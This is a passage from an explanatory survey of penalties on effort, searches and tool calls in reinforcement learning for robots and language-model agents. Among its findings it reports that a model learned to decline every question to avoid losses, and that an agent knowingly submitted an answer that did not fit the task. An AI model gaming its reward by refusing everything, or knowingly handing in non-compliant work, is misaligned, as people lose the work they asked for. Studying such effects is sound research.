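A weight that works for one task can fail on another. Peri and colleagues trained a simulated dog to run, and it ran with a weight of 0.01 but crawled with 0.1, although 0.1 was fine for walking. The right weight also depends on the robot's size. *Energy-Efficient Gait Adaptation via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) reports that a weight of 0.5 left a robot called AlienGo in a crouch, with too little torque to hold itself up, while a smaller robot had walked stably with weights up to 1.

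In the extreme case, the robot stops moving. *World Models as Reference Trajectories for Rapid Motor Adaptation* (2025) shows a simulated humanoid whose actions shrank toward zero over training under a simple squared penalty. The remedy was to penalize only the part of an action above 0.5, so that the humanoid could try moderate movements without penalty. With the paper's weight of 0.2, the penalty for an action of 0.4 falls from 0.032 to zero, and the penalty for a full action of 1 falls from 0.2 to 0.05.

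The formula for the task reward can make a robot more likely to stand still. In *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues (2023) rewarded a robot in proportion to e^(−d²), where d is the difference between its velocity and the commanded one. If the command is 0.5 metres per second, a robot that stands still collects e^(−0.25), or 78 percent, of the full reward. Walking can add only the remaining 22 percent, and it brings penalties for energy, slipping feet and jerky motion. Aractingi and colleagues found that their robot could learn to stand still.

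### Raising the cost after the robot can move

Aractingi and colleagues avoided this by multiplying all the penalties by a factor that rose from 0 to 1 during training. They took the idea from *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, by Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019). Hwangbo's team had noticed that low penalties produced unnatural motion and high ones made the robot stand still. In that study the factor k starts at 0.3, and the program replaces it with k^0.997 after every training iteration. It reaches 0.41 after 100 iterations, 0.76 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000. The penalty for missing the commanded speed stays at full strength, so the robot first learns to move and then to move efficiently.

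Aractingi and colleagues tested their schedule for delaying the penalties with three runs per condition. Robots trained without it learned more slowly, varied more from run to run and ended with a lower reward. They incurred low penalties but followed the commanded speed poorly. Robots trained with the schedule but on rough ground from the start also followed the speed poorly, so delaying the penalties was not enough on its own.

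Other designers keep penalties at zero or very weak until the controller has learned the skill. *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026) trains a controller for an electric vehicle in five phases. The energy weight is zero while the controller learns to steer, stop and recover from disturbances, and rises to 0.3 in the last phase. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate policy in each of two stages. A humanoid that has fallen over may have to lower its torso for seconds before it can rise, so useful movements can look like failures. In the first stage, with very weak penalties, a simulated robot finds some way to get up, typically a violent one that takes less than a second. In the second, another policy learns to imitate that motion at an eighth of the speed, under strong penalties on its movements. This resembles the method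 of Colas and colleagues, except that the first stage uses the task reward.

An energy penalty added late in training can still reduce what a robot can do. *Learning Energy-Efficient Air–Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (2026) started five training runs from the same robot, which had learned to climb without an energy penalty, and gave the penalty a different weight in each run. The energy used to climb one step fell from 740 joules with no penalty to 505 with the largest. Reliability fell mostly at the smaller weights, then held steady until the penalty became large. The paper compares energy only between episodes in which the robot climbed the same number of steps, because a robot that climbs less would otherwise look efficient.

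In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) measured how an energy penalty changed a robot's movements. They trained four-legged robots on stairs, slopes and rough ground, with 12 runs per condition, and raised the penalty steadily over 12,000 iterations. Cost of transport is the energy a robot uses divided by its weight and the distance it covers.

| | No energy cost | Rising energy cost |
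|---|---|---|
| Cost of transport on flat ground | 1.18 | 0.28 |
| Gait | bounding | trotting |
| Terrain difficulty reached | 3.72 | 3.11 |

The robots with the energy cost lifted their feet 2.3 centimetres on flat ground and 5.7 on uneven ground, while those without it took high steps everywhere. The cost therefore narrowed the range of movement mainly where the ground didn't require higher steps. It also made the robots more dependable outside the simulation. On a real course with two platforms and a ramp, the robot with the energy cost succeeded in four of five attempts and the one without it in none. The second robot probably failed because it bounded, which left it in the air about a quarter of the time and made small timing errors dangerous.

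Kordos and colleagues argue that a robot trained with an energy penalty can handle rough terrain only if it sees the ground. Blind robots with the penalty reached a difficulty of only 1.4, but in the appendix blind robots without it did no better, so the penalty can't be what held them back. The study also has no run with the penalty at full weight from the start, so it shows how the penalty affected the finished gait but not whether raising it slowly helped the robots explore. Most of the other studies have the same gap, because they measure how a trained robot moves and not what it tried while learning.

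Penalizing effort early in training isn't always harmful. In *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, the extra penalty on positive work is strongest at the start and then fades. During that period, the simulation tilts gravity to help the robot forward, as if it were walking downhill. Moving takes little effort, so the robot can explore without incurring much of the penalty.

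### Letting the agent's progress set the charge

A schedule works only if the designer can guess when the robot will have learned to move. Peri and colleagues avoid the guess by calculating two changes to the network at each update, g_R to improve the task reward and g_E to save energy. They remove the part of g_E that would affect the task:

g_E′ = g_E − (g_R·g_E / g_R·g_R)·g_R

If the task-reward gradient g_R is (1, 0) and the energy gradient g_E is (−0.6, 0.8), the method removes the part of g_E that opposes g_R. The result, g_E′, is (0, 0.8), and following it doesn't change the task reward, to a first approximation. The method also shrinks g_E′ whenever it is larger than g_R. Across ten simulated tasks, agents trained this way used 64 percent less energy than agents trained without an energy cost, with similar task performance.

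The limit on size may matter most for exploration. In the valley, an agent that hasn't found the top has almost no task reward to follow, so g_R is close to zero and the energy change would be too. Peri and colleagues didn't test such a task, but one of their comparisons is consistent with this idea. A related method without the limit earned almost nothing on all four humanoid tasks, and its robots fell over while hardly using their motors. Peri and colleagues suspect the missing limit was the reason.

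An energy cost can also speed up learning. On two of the humanoid tasks, walking and running, robots learned faster with Peri and colleagues' method, or with a fixed weight of 0.1, than with the tasks' default rewards. This could be because the cost discourages wild movements that end in a fall, but the study doesn't test that.

*Practice Is Not Free* (2026) penalises each whole attempt by a robot practising several tasks, based on the time taken, the distance its joints travel and each call for human help. A scheduler picks the attempt with the highest expected improvement after subtracting these penalties, which is the net-value formula with three penalty terms. It estimates improvement from the robot's record of successes and failures. A task at which the robot has never succeeded shows no improvement, so unless the scheduler reserves some attempts for such tasks, it could stop choosing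 them for the same reason that the car stops pushing.

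## Language models that pay to check before answering

A language model can read the penalty for each step in its instructions, whereas the car in the valley had to learn it from rewards. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested whether an agent that knows the penalty for checking then checks the right amount. In three tasks, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, could gather evidence or commit to an answer, and the penalty for gathering evidence varied from problem to problem. Knowing the penalty was rarely enough. The model also needed to know, before checking, how likely each possible answer was. With those probabilities, it did far better on one task and slightly better on the other two.

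### A price that multiplies the reward

In all three tasks a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and each check multiplies the reward by a discount. If every check has the same discount γ, then

reward = γ^t for a right answer after t checks, and 0 for a wrong answer

With γ = 0.6, a right answer earns 1 without checking, 0.6 after one check and 0.36 after two. Reasoning does not reduce the reward, so this discount is a kind of action cost. However, it multiplies the reward, whereas the costs in earlier cases were subtracted from it.

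A wrong answer earns 0 however many checks came before it, so, as with ordinary discounting, trying is never worse than giving up. If each check subtracted a penalty instead, the agent would lose reward on failed attempts too, as the wolf did. Each further check also reduces the reward by less than the one before.

A multiplied penalty and a subtracted penalty can lead an agent to opposite choices. Suppose the agent can answer a question from memory or search once first. With a multiplied penalty, it should search if γ times its chance of being right after searching is higher than its chance without searching. With a subtracted penalty, it should search if searching raises its chance of being right by more than the penalty.

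| Question | Chance from memory | Chance after a search | Reward for searching, multiplied by 0.5 | Reward for searching, minus 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.05 (search) | 0.00 (answer) |
| Familiar | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.45 (answer) | 0.80 (search) |

A discount that multiplies the reward therefore does little to discourage searches that will probably fail, and language models make many of these. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models search repeatedly for answers to unanswerable questions. Access to search raised their accuracy on answerable questions by 24.0 percent on average but lowered their accuracy at declining unanswerable ones by 12.8 percent. If every answer to an unanswerable question earns 0, the discounted reward is also 0, however many times the model searches.

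Subtracting the cost of checks from an agent's score penalizes excessive checking. In an example from *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), an agent could pay to inspect up to 14 options before choosing one. An untrained model and a trained one found the same leading option, worth 93.29, within the first few inspections. The untrained model still inspected all 14, paid 134 and ended with −40.71. The trained model stopped after eight inspections, paid 27 and ended with 66.29.

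### Three boxes and one prize

The simplest of Ding and colleagues' tasks is a puzzle with three boxes, one of which contains a prize. On each turn, the agent either checks a box, which multiplies the final reward by γ, or guesses a box and ends the game. The researchers generated 100 puzzles, with γ between 0 and 1 and different probabilities of each box containing the prize. They ran the model with and without these probabilities in its instructions, and with step-by-step reasoning on and off. The table shows the share of games in which the model made the best choices throughout, with the average reward in brackets.

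| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities not stated | 11% (0.441) | 23% (0.476) |
| Probabilities stated | 20% (0.436) | 94% (0.625) |

Perfect play earned a reward of 0.649. The model needed both the probabilities and the chance to reason about them. In one game the boxes had probabilities of 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28, and γ was 0.2. With reasoning off, the model checked the least likely box, then the most likely one, and then guessed the third. That plan has an expected reward of about 0.05, compared with 0.68 for guessing the most likely box at once. With reasoning on, the model calculated that checking first had an expected reward of 0.192 and guessed immediately.

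The 23 percent is weaker evidence of bad reasoning than it looks. An agent that isn't given the probabilities has to treat the boxes as equally likely. With perfect reasoning, it would earn an average of 0.50 over the eleven discounts from 0 to 1, compared with the model's 0.476. When the probabilities were withheld in the same game, the model correctly calculated that a guess was worth 0.33 and a check was worth less, but it had no way to tell which box to guess.

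### A rule that checks too often

The simple rule for the puzzle in the main text of *Calibrate-Then-Act* is to guess the likeliest box if its probability is greater than γ, and otherwise to check it. This rule is exact when two boxes are left. Checking either box reveals where the prize is, so checking is worth γ and guessing is worth the probability of the likelier box.

With three boxes, an empty box still leaves two candidates. Checking is then worth less than γ, and the rule can recommend a check that isn't worth its price. An agent only continues after finding an empty box, so every sensible plan is to check some number of boxes in order of probability and then guess the next one. If the probabilities in descending order are p₁, p₂ and so on, a plan with up to m checks is worth

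γp₁ + γ²p₂ + … + γ^m·p_m + γ^m·p_(m+1)

Here are two puzzles with γ = 0.6:

| Probabilities | Guess now | Check one, then guess | Check up to two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.45, 0.28, 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.438 | 0.468 |

The most likely box has a probability below 0.6 in both puzzles, so an agent following the rule would check in both. But when the probabilities are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, it should guess, because checking is worth it only if γ is above about 0.618.

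This mistake doesn't affect the reported scores, because Ding and colleagues scored the model against an algorithm in their appendix instead. That algorithm compares guessing now with checking and then continuing in the best way, and their proof covers it. It guesses in the puzzle where the rule wrongly checks. The rule can err only by checking when it should guess. A check is never worth more than γ, so guessing is always the right choice when the most likely box has a probability above γ.

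With probabilities of 0.45, 0.28 and 0.27, an agent that considers only one check would guess, even though it would do better if it were ready to check twice. The one-step stopping rule has the same weakness when gains arrive late. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) addresses this weakness for agents that acquire tools one at a time, where success requires every necessary tool and each tool's cost is subtracted from the payoff. The training procedure compares the payoff for stopping now with the best payoff at any later stopping point, so the agent can learn to continue when the next tool is useless by itself.

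### Weitzman's costly search

The puzzle is a variant of a problem that the economist Martin Weitzman solved in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). A searcher faces closed boxes with unknown rewards and can keep only the best reward found. Opening a box costs a fee and takes time, so the searcher faces both kinds of price, since the fee is subtracted and the delay discounts later rewards.

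His solution gives each box a reservation price, the certain reward that would make the searcher indifferent between taking it and opening the box. If the fee is c, the discount for the delay is β and the reward in the box is x, the reservation price z satisfies

z = −c + β·E[max(x, z)]

where E stands for the expected value. The searcher always opens the box with the highest reservation price next, and stops once the best reward found so far is higher than the reservation price of every closed box.

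Weitzman's example shows that a risky trial can deserve to go first even when it is slower, more expensive and less valuable on average. A company is deciding which of two research projects, alpha and omega, to try first, with a discount rate of 10 percent per period. Alpha costs 15, takes one period and saves the company either 100 or 55, with equal chances. Omega costs 20, takes two periods and saves 240 with a probability of 0.2 and nothing otherwise. Alone, alpha is worth 55.5 and omega 19.7. But the company should start with omega, because its reservation price is about 58.0, compared with 55.8 for alpha. Starting with omega is worth 56.3, and starting with alpha is worth 55.9. The company can skip alpha if omega succeeds and still try it if omega fails.

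Ding and colleagues' puzzle breaks two of Weitzman's assumptions. He assumed that the boxes are independent, but in the puzzle an empty box makes the others more likely to hold the prize. Weitzman warned that the best strategy could become very complicated if the rewards were related. He also assumed that the searcher has to open a box before taking its contents, but the agent in the puzzle can guess a closed one. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg (2019), in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, note that no simple ranking of the boxes is always optimal once the searcher can take a closed box. They cite Laura Doval's three-box example, in which what the searcher finds in one box determines which of the others to open next.

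The puzzle is easy because there is only one prize. The agent stops when it finds the prize and otherwise learns only that a box is empty, so it can fix the order of its checks in advance. The 94 percent shows that the model can do the arithmetic in an easy case, but real searches for information are rarely this simple. *Online Pandora's Box for Contextual LLM Cascading* (2026) studies a problem closer to Weitzman's, with language models as the boxes. A program has to decide which model to query next and when to stop, while learning from experience how good each model's answers are and what they cost.

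### Answering from memory or looking it up

In Ding and colleagues' second task, the model answered 1,000 questions from PopQA, which includes many questions about little-known facts. It could answer immediately or retrieve a passage first. Retrieving a passage multiplied its reward by a discount between 0.1 and 0.65. Its instructions always included the discount and the average chance of a right answer after retrieval. In one condition, they also included an estimate of its chance of answering that question correctly from memory.

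| Agent | Retrieved | Right answers | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieves | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always retrieves | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Model, reasoning off | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Model, reasoning on | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Model, reasoning on, with estimate | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

Retrieval raises the average chance of a right answer from 0.226 to 0.578, so it breaks even at a discount of 0.226/0.578, or 0.39. An agent that considered only the discount, retrieving whenever it was above 0.39, would earn about 0.26. With reasoning off, the model did worse than that because it retrieved almost every time, whatever the discount. With reasoning on, it did better, so it must have been able to tell, to some extent, which questions it could answer without retrieval. But its choices depended only weakly on the discount. According to Ding and colleagues, it tended to answer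 when it could produce a plausible candidate and to retrieve when it couldn't.

With the estimate, the model retrieved about as often overall, but more where the price was low and less where it was high. The reward rose by only 0.010, which is roughly the sampling error to expect with 1,000 questions, and Ding and colleagues give no significance test for this task. The shift in the model's choices is stronger evidence than the gain in reward.

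The researchers produced the estimate by asking the model how confident it was and then correcting the stated confidence using questions with known answers. A calibrated forecaster is right, for instance, on 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence. The model was poorly calibrated, with an average gap of 0.618 between its confidence and its accuracy. The correction reduced the gap to 0.029. Since the model was right about 23 percent of the time from memory, the original gap implies an average confidence of about 84 percent if it was overconfident throughout. An agent that relied on this figure would almost never retrieve, even with no penalty for doing so, because retrieval offers only a 58 percent chance of success.

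To respond well to prices, an agent needs estimates that are calibrated and that also separate the questions the model can answer from those it can't. An estimator that gave the same figure, 22.6 percent, for every question would be perfectly calibrated on average, but the agent couldn't use it to identify which questions it knew, so it could do no better than the 0.26 available from looking at the price alone.

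*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied tool-using agents that kept searching after judging their results useless. Telling them the cost of a call, or even the rule for when to stop, did not reliably make them base that decision on the evidence. When the instructions gave a budget, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered at the deadline, whatever it was. Allowing Qwen3-8B to answer without evidence made it stop earlier, but it did so regardless of what it had found.

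An agent can also misjudge how much work remains. *BAGEN* (2026) asked five frontier models to predict, partway through a task, how much more of a budget they would need. Their estimates were too optimistic, and they were slow to recognise that an attempt was failing. Such an agent would underestimate how much of its budget continuing would use, even if it knew exactly how much each step used.

### Opening a file of unknown format

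Ding and colleagues' third task was to answer a question about a data file without knowing its format. The model had to find out which character separated the columns, which quotation mark the file used and whether to skip the first row. It could run a test that revealed one of these settings, or write and run code based on a guess at all three. Tests and code runs had separate discounts, and the discount for one run was equivalent to that for half a test, one test, two tests or four tests.

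The file's name gave hints about its format. For example, a file with "tsv" in its name was more likely to have tabs between its columns. Ding and colleagues trained a small separate network to turn these hints into probabilities. It predicted a setting correctly 67 percent of the time, about as well as the hints allowed.

If the three predictions are independent, all three are correct about 30 percent of the time. Suppose each test multiplies the reward by 0.8. The agent can test all three settings and then run its code, or run the code first and test all three only if it fails.

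| Price of a code run | Test everything, then run | Run first |
|---|---|---|
| half a test | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| one test | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| two tests | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| four tests | 0.21 | 0.18 |

A good agent should therefore change its approach with the price. (It can also test only the setting it is least sure of, which may beat both plans.)

The model without the network's probabilities always tested first. Ding and colleagues then trained it by reinforcement learning on the discounted reward, using 1,400 files and all four ratios between the penalties for testing and for running code. After training, it ran 2.13 tests per file, down from 2.67, and its reward rose from 0.229 to 0.259, but it still tested first at every ratio. A model trained the same way with the network's probabilities in its instructions sometimes ran code first, more often when the penalty for doing so was small, and its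 reward was 0.268.

The advantage from the probabilities was largest where testing first is a mistake. It was 0.022 when a run cost half as much as a test and 0.012 when it cost the same. At the two higher prices, the difference was not significant. Ding and colleagues also compared the trained model with a fixed policy that used the probabilities but always ran code first. The model was significantly better only when a run cost four times as much as a test. At the other prices, most of its advantage may therefore have come from better guesses about the format rather than a better response to price.

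Bad probabilities can be worse than none. When the researchers replaced the network's output with equal probabilities for every option, or corrupted 40 percent of its predictions, the reward fell to 0.251, below the 0.259 of the model trained without probabilities. When they assigned 95 percent confidence to wrong options, it fell to 0.203, as the model kept running code that failed.

Ding and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone didn't teach the model what the file names imply. Another possible reason is that the model rarely or never tried running code first. The training method, GRPO, had the model attempt each task eight times and reinforced the attempts that scored above the group's average. If all eight attempts started with a test, comparing them couldn't show that running code first would have scored higher.

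Training on task rewards can also produce the opposite habit. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) put language-model agents into text-based environments with no task and up to 100 steps to explore. Agents trained only to complete tasks tended to stop early or return to the same few places. When given a task, such agents act on what they already believe before finding out how the environment works. To remedy this, Ye and colleagues alternated ordinary training with episodes that rewarded the agent for the share of important places, objects and possible actions it discovered.

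### Paying for each search during training

*MASH* (Gul, Cardie and Goyal, 2025), first titled *Pay-Per-Search Models Are Abstention Models*, gives more evidence that a penalty for checking works only if the model tries different amounts of checking. The study trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions with up to five searches and penalized searches throughout training. As in Ding and colleagues' tasks, the penalty multiplied the reward for a right answer. But it applied only to searches beyond the fewest used in any correct attempt, out of 16 attempts at the same question. If no attempt succeeded without a search, the first search carried no penalty.

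Gul and colleagues compared three sizes of per-step penalty. The table shows their effects on Natural Questions, a set of questions that usually need at most one search. A search counts as unnecessary if another attempt at the same question got the right answer without searching.

| Price | Reward left after one unnecessary search | Questions answered without searching | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
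| Lenient | 0.90 | 0.2% | 59.8% |
| Halving | 0.50 | 35.2% | 54.4% |
| Strict | 0 | 36.4% | 56.4% |

With the lenient penalty, the model searched almost every time, since each search took away only a tenth of its reward. With the strict penalty, it answered more than a third of the questions from memory and got 57 percent of those right, about the same rate as when it searched. It had evidently learned which questions it could answer. On HotPotQA, where questions often need several searches, a model trained with no penalty made 3.00 searches per question and got 56.3 percent right. A model trained with the strict penalty made 1.10 searches per question and got 53.3 percent right.

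These results depended on an earlier stage of training. Before the reinforcement learning, Gul and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 examples in which a larger model had made a randomly chosen number of searches, from none to two. About 35 percent of the examples had wrong answers, and the number of searches was unrelated to the model's knowledge. The examples only made the model vary how often it searched, so that the reinforcement learning could compare different numbers of searches.

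Without this preparation, the higher penalties often made the model settle on the same number of searches for every question. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, another set of questions that need several searches, both the strict penalty and a milder one that took off 20 percent per extra search made the model stop searching altogether. Its accuracy was about 10 percent, compared with 44 to 46 percent after the preparation. On Natural Questions, the halving penalty without preparation made the model search once for every question. A similar preparation might have helped the file-reading agent, if its problem was that it never ran code first.

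The collapse got worse when Gul and colleagues replaced the search engine with a helper that always returned the correct answer. The best policy was still to answer known questions from memory and ask about the rest, but within 50 training steps every model learned to ask every time, even under the strict penalty. Because asking always worked, the models settled on it before learning which questions they could answer from memory.

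The trained models could also decline questions they couldn't answer. Gul and colleagues took away the search tool and counted any attempt to search as declining. After training with the strict penalty, the model declined 85 percent of the Natural Questions items that the original model always got wrong and 19 percent of those it always got right. Before the reinforcement learning, the figures were 66 and 65 percent.

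A comparison model trained without search received a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Within 25 training steps it declined every question. A model that is right 26 percent of the time, about what Qwen2.5-3B could reach on Natural Questions from memory, loses 0.48 per question on average if it answers them all. It would do best to answer only the questions it is more likely to get right than wrong, but it first has to learn to recognise them. Declining everything stops the losses immediately, much as the wolf stopped its losses by running into the rock.

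## Language models choosing between thinking and using tools

Ding and colleagues discounted the model's reward for each check but not for reasoning. This encourages the model to work things out internally, even when looking at one file would settle the question. But reasoning only rearranges what the model already knows, so it can't expose an error in the beliefs it starts from. In 2025, researchers described language models that reasoned too much and checked too little, although nobody had penalized them for checking. Studies from 2026 mostly describe models that rely on tools too much, and many training methods now penalize tool calls.

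### Reasoning in place of looking

Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, studied 19 language models that tried to fix real software problems from the SWE-bench Verified test set. At each step, an agent could act, for instance by editing a file or running a test, or reason about what would happen if it did. Cuadron and colleagues define overthinking as relying on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback, so an agent that thinks for a long time and then runs the test is not overthinking.

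Claude 3.5 Sonnet read about 4,000 records of attempts and scored each from 0 to 10 for three habits: planning repeatedly without acting, issuing a chain of dependent actions without waiting for the first result, and ending the task because of a predicted outcome. It did not know whether the fix had worked. On 20 records that four experts also scored, its scores correlated strongly with theirs.

Models trained for extended reasoning averaged a score of 3.5, compared with 2.2 for the others. In both groups, models with higher scores fixed fewer problems. Each extra point went with a drop in the share of problems fixed of about 8 percentage points for the reasoning models and 16 for the others.

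This correlation is weak evidence that overthinking causes failure. An agent that gives up without testing its fix will usually fail, whatever led it to give up, and a weak model may both plan and code badly. Using the overthinking score to choose between attempts gives stronger evidence. OpenAI's o1 solved 21.0 percent of the problems at its low reasoning setting, for $400. When Cuadron and colleagues ran it twice and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score, it solved 27.3 percent for $800. With three attempts it solved 30.3 percent for $1,200, slightly more than the 29.1 percent from a single attempt at the high setting, which cost $1,400. Choosing between two attempts at random would have left the rate at about 21 percent, so the score helps identify the better attempt. However, it may partly reflect the general quality of the work, not only the balance between thinking and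 acting.

Setting o1 to think less did not reduce its overthinking. Its average overthinking score was 2.77 at the low setting and 2.43 at the high setting. Using its built-in format for calling tools made a much bigger difference, lowering the score from 2.43 to 1.05 and raising the share of problems it solved from 29.1 to 47.7 percent. On a separate test of multi-step tool use, the same change raised its result only from 36 to 41 percent, so Cuadron and colleagues doubt that the format accounts for the whole improvement.

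### Spending tokens on more steps

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so researchers can compare thinking and acting by how many tokens each uses. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) asked how an agent should use extra tokens. They tested the open model Gemma 3 12B on 62 tasks in WebArena, which contains copies of websites such as a shop and a forum, with a limit of 30 steps per task.

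To make the agent act for longer, they told it to reconsider whenever it declared a task finished, and it could then continue using the site. To make it think for longer, they told it up to four times to keep thinking before each action. They also tried sampling three, five or seven possible actions at each step and taking the most common one.

The agent originally succeeded on 23.8 percent of the tasks. For the same number of tokens, acting longer worked best and reached at least 28 percent, while thinking longer levelled off at about 26 percent. Voting between actions used the most tokens and helped least. When told to check its work, the agent changed its decision about a quarter of the time. When told to think again, it changed its action 15 percent of the time, usually just by reordering the same subtasks.

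The gap between acting longer and thinking longer is one or two tasks, because each of the 62 tasks counts for 1.6 percentage points. Too many checks also sometimes led the agent to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

Shen and colleagues trained agents with different step limits. A step limit works like a crude penalty on steps, because steps carry no penalty up to the limit and are unavailable after it. An agent trained with a limit of 5 steps learned quickly but later tended to stop early, even when it had many more steps available. With a limit of 20, successful attempts often included aimless clicks and returns to earlier pages, so training at first reinforced these along with the useful steps.

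The remedy was to start with a limit of 10 and raise it to 30 during training. The table shows the percentage completed of all 812 WebArena tasks and of 427 WebVoyager tasks, which use live websites.

| Step limit in training | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.8 | 18.3 |
| 10 | 59.1 | 23.8 |
| 30 | 45.2 | 19.0 |
| Rising from 10 to 30 | 64.8 | 26.1 |

With the rising limit, the agent first learned to finish in fewer steps. As the limit increased, it took more steps, searched more and backtracked more. In a task about apple pie recipes, it had kept returning to the first recipe it found, but now it went back to the list and tried others. It also wrote fewer tokens per step, although the reward did not discourage long reasoning.

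This schedule is the reverse of those for walking robots, which began with a low penalty on energy use and raised it later. The schedules probably differ because a robot has to discover how to move at all, while Gemma could already browse and mainly needed clear feedback about which steps had helped.

Taking more steps doesn't make up for careless thinking. One trained agent found that a software project dated from 2021 and submitted it anyway, although the task asked for one from 2022. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that agents that thought longer and called tools less often outperformed agents that thought briefly and called tools often. More than 70 percent of the longer-thinking agents' calls succeeded. The two results are compatible, since a call can supply a missing fact while reasoning determines which fact to look for.

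### Newer models that call too often

*CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined 221 attempts by two sizes of the open model Qwen3.5 at GAIA, a collection of long tasks that require tools such as web search. It counted a tool call as removable if the agent could have dropped it, or merged it with a neighbouring call, and still had the evidence for its answer. About 83 percent of the attempts contained at least one removable call, and 68 percent of all calls were removable. The larger model was only slightly better than the smaller one.

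These figures overstate how badly the models chose, because Ye and colleagues judged the calls with hindsight. An agent that searches three sites for a fact and finds it on the third has made two removable calls, but those calls may have been worth making, since the agent couldn't have known which site to try first.

Repeated calls are harder to justify than fruitless searches. Ye and colleagues found that repeated calls were less common but more closely associated with wrong answers, as was overlooking a clue that had already appeared. Some agents repeated a call until they reached the limit and never answered.

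Total processing also grows faster than the number of calls, because each result stays in the model's input and the model processes it again on every later turn. If all results are equally long, an agent that makes 3 calls processes 6 results in total, counting repeats, while one that makes 15 calls processes 120, which is 20 times as much processing for five times as many calls. Rewarding an agent only for the right answer does not discourage this extra processing.

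### Charging for each call

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, introduced an early training reward of this kind, called OTC. It multiplies the reward for a right answer by a factor that shrinks with each tool call. In one version, the factor after m calls is

efficiency = cos(π·m/(2m + c))

where a larger c makes the charge milder. With c = 2, a right answer keeps its whole reward after no calls, 0.71 after one, 0.50 after two and 0.38 after three. With c = 4, it keeps 0.87 after one call.

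Another version uses GRPO, the training method that compares several attempts at the same question. This version compares the number of calls in each attempt with the fewest any successful attempt has needed, much like the search penalty Gul and colleagues used. The model therefore doesn't lose reward for calls the question appears to require.

OTC reduced tool calls by up to 68.3 percent with similar accuracy. Wang and colleagues also report that tool productivity, the number of correct answers divided by the number of tool calls, rose by up to 215.4 percent. But productivity can rise while accuracy falls. For example, an agent that gets 60 answers right with 100 calls has a productivity of 0.6, while one that gets 50 right with 40 calls has a productivity of 1.25.

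Later studies found different effects of such a penalty on accuracy. *AdaTIR* (2026) reports that OTC lowered the accuracy of a small model, in one case by 14.2 percent. The comparison is uneven because OTC allowed three calls per question and AdaTIR's own method only one. *ToolSciVer* (2026) added an OTC-style term to the training of a model that checks scientific claims with visual tools, and changed nothing else. Calls fell from 1.05 to 0.74 per example, and accuracy rose by 4 to 5 percentage points on both test sets.

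Measuring attempts against the fewest calls can penalize necessary searches. Suppose a question needs two searches, but one attempt guesses the answer correctly without searching. The fewest calls is now zero, so every attempt that made the two searches loses reward for two extra calls. As the model searches less, lucky guesses make up more of its successes, and the standard becomes stricter.

Ye and colleagues trained a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters on a conventional efficiency reward, and it drifted toward making no tool calls. Once the model makes no calls in any of its attempts at a question, comparing those attempts can't show that a call would have helped.

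### Charging less on hard questions

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, make the charge depend on how often the model succeeds. Their method, EAPO, has the model attempt each question 16 times, at least twice without tools, and sets the reward for each attempt to

reward = [d + (1 − d)·exp(−β × extra calls)] × ordinary reward

Here d is the share of the 16 attempts that failed, extra calls are those beyond the fewest in any successful attempt, and β sets the strength of the charge. With β = 0.5, a right answer keeps the following share of its reward:

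| Successful attempts | d | 1 extra call | 2 extra calls | 4 extra calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 16 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 8 of 16 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 2 of 16 | 0.875 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

A correct answer keeps at least the share d, however many calls the model makes. The main experiments used β = 1, which would lower the middle column to 0.35, 0.57 and 0.89.

The penalty's effect on learning depends on how an answer's reward compares with the group's average. Suppose 12 attempts at a question succeed, six with no extra calls and six with two. With β = 0.5, the average reward is 0.57, and a correct answer with two extra calls earns less than that, so it becomes less likely even though it is right. If only two attempts succeed, one with no extra calls and one with two, the average is 0.12. The answer with two extra calls then earns 0.92, which is 2.5 standard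 deviations above average. If the penalty ignored difficulty, that answer would earn 0.37, only 1.1 standard deviations above average, and the model would still learn from it, but less than half as strongly.

The penalty is also weak early in training, when the model fails often and d is high. Chen and colleagues found that different values of β made little difference for about the first 25 training steps. EAPO needs no schedule because the penalty on each question rises as the model learns to answer it.

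Chen and colleagues compared EAPO with plain GRPO on five sets of mathematics problems, where the main tool is a Python interpreter, and four sets of questions that require search. They scored the mathematics by the percentage of right answers and the search questions by F1, which measures overlap with the right answer.

| Model and task | GRPO score | GRPO calls | EAPO score | EAPO calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
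| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 51.7 | 1.13 | 55.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, search | 36.3 | 2.54 | 42.9 | 2.01 |
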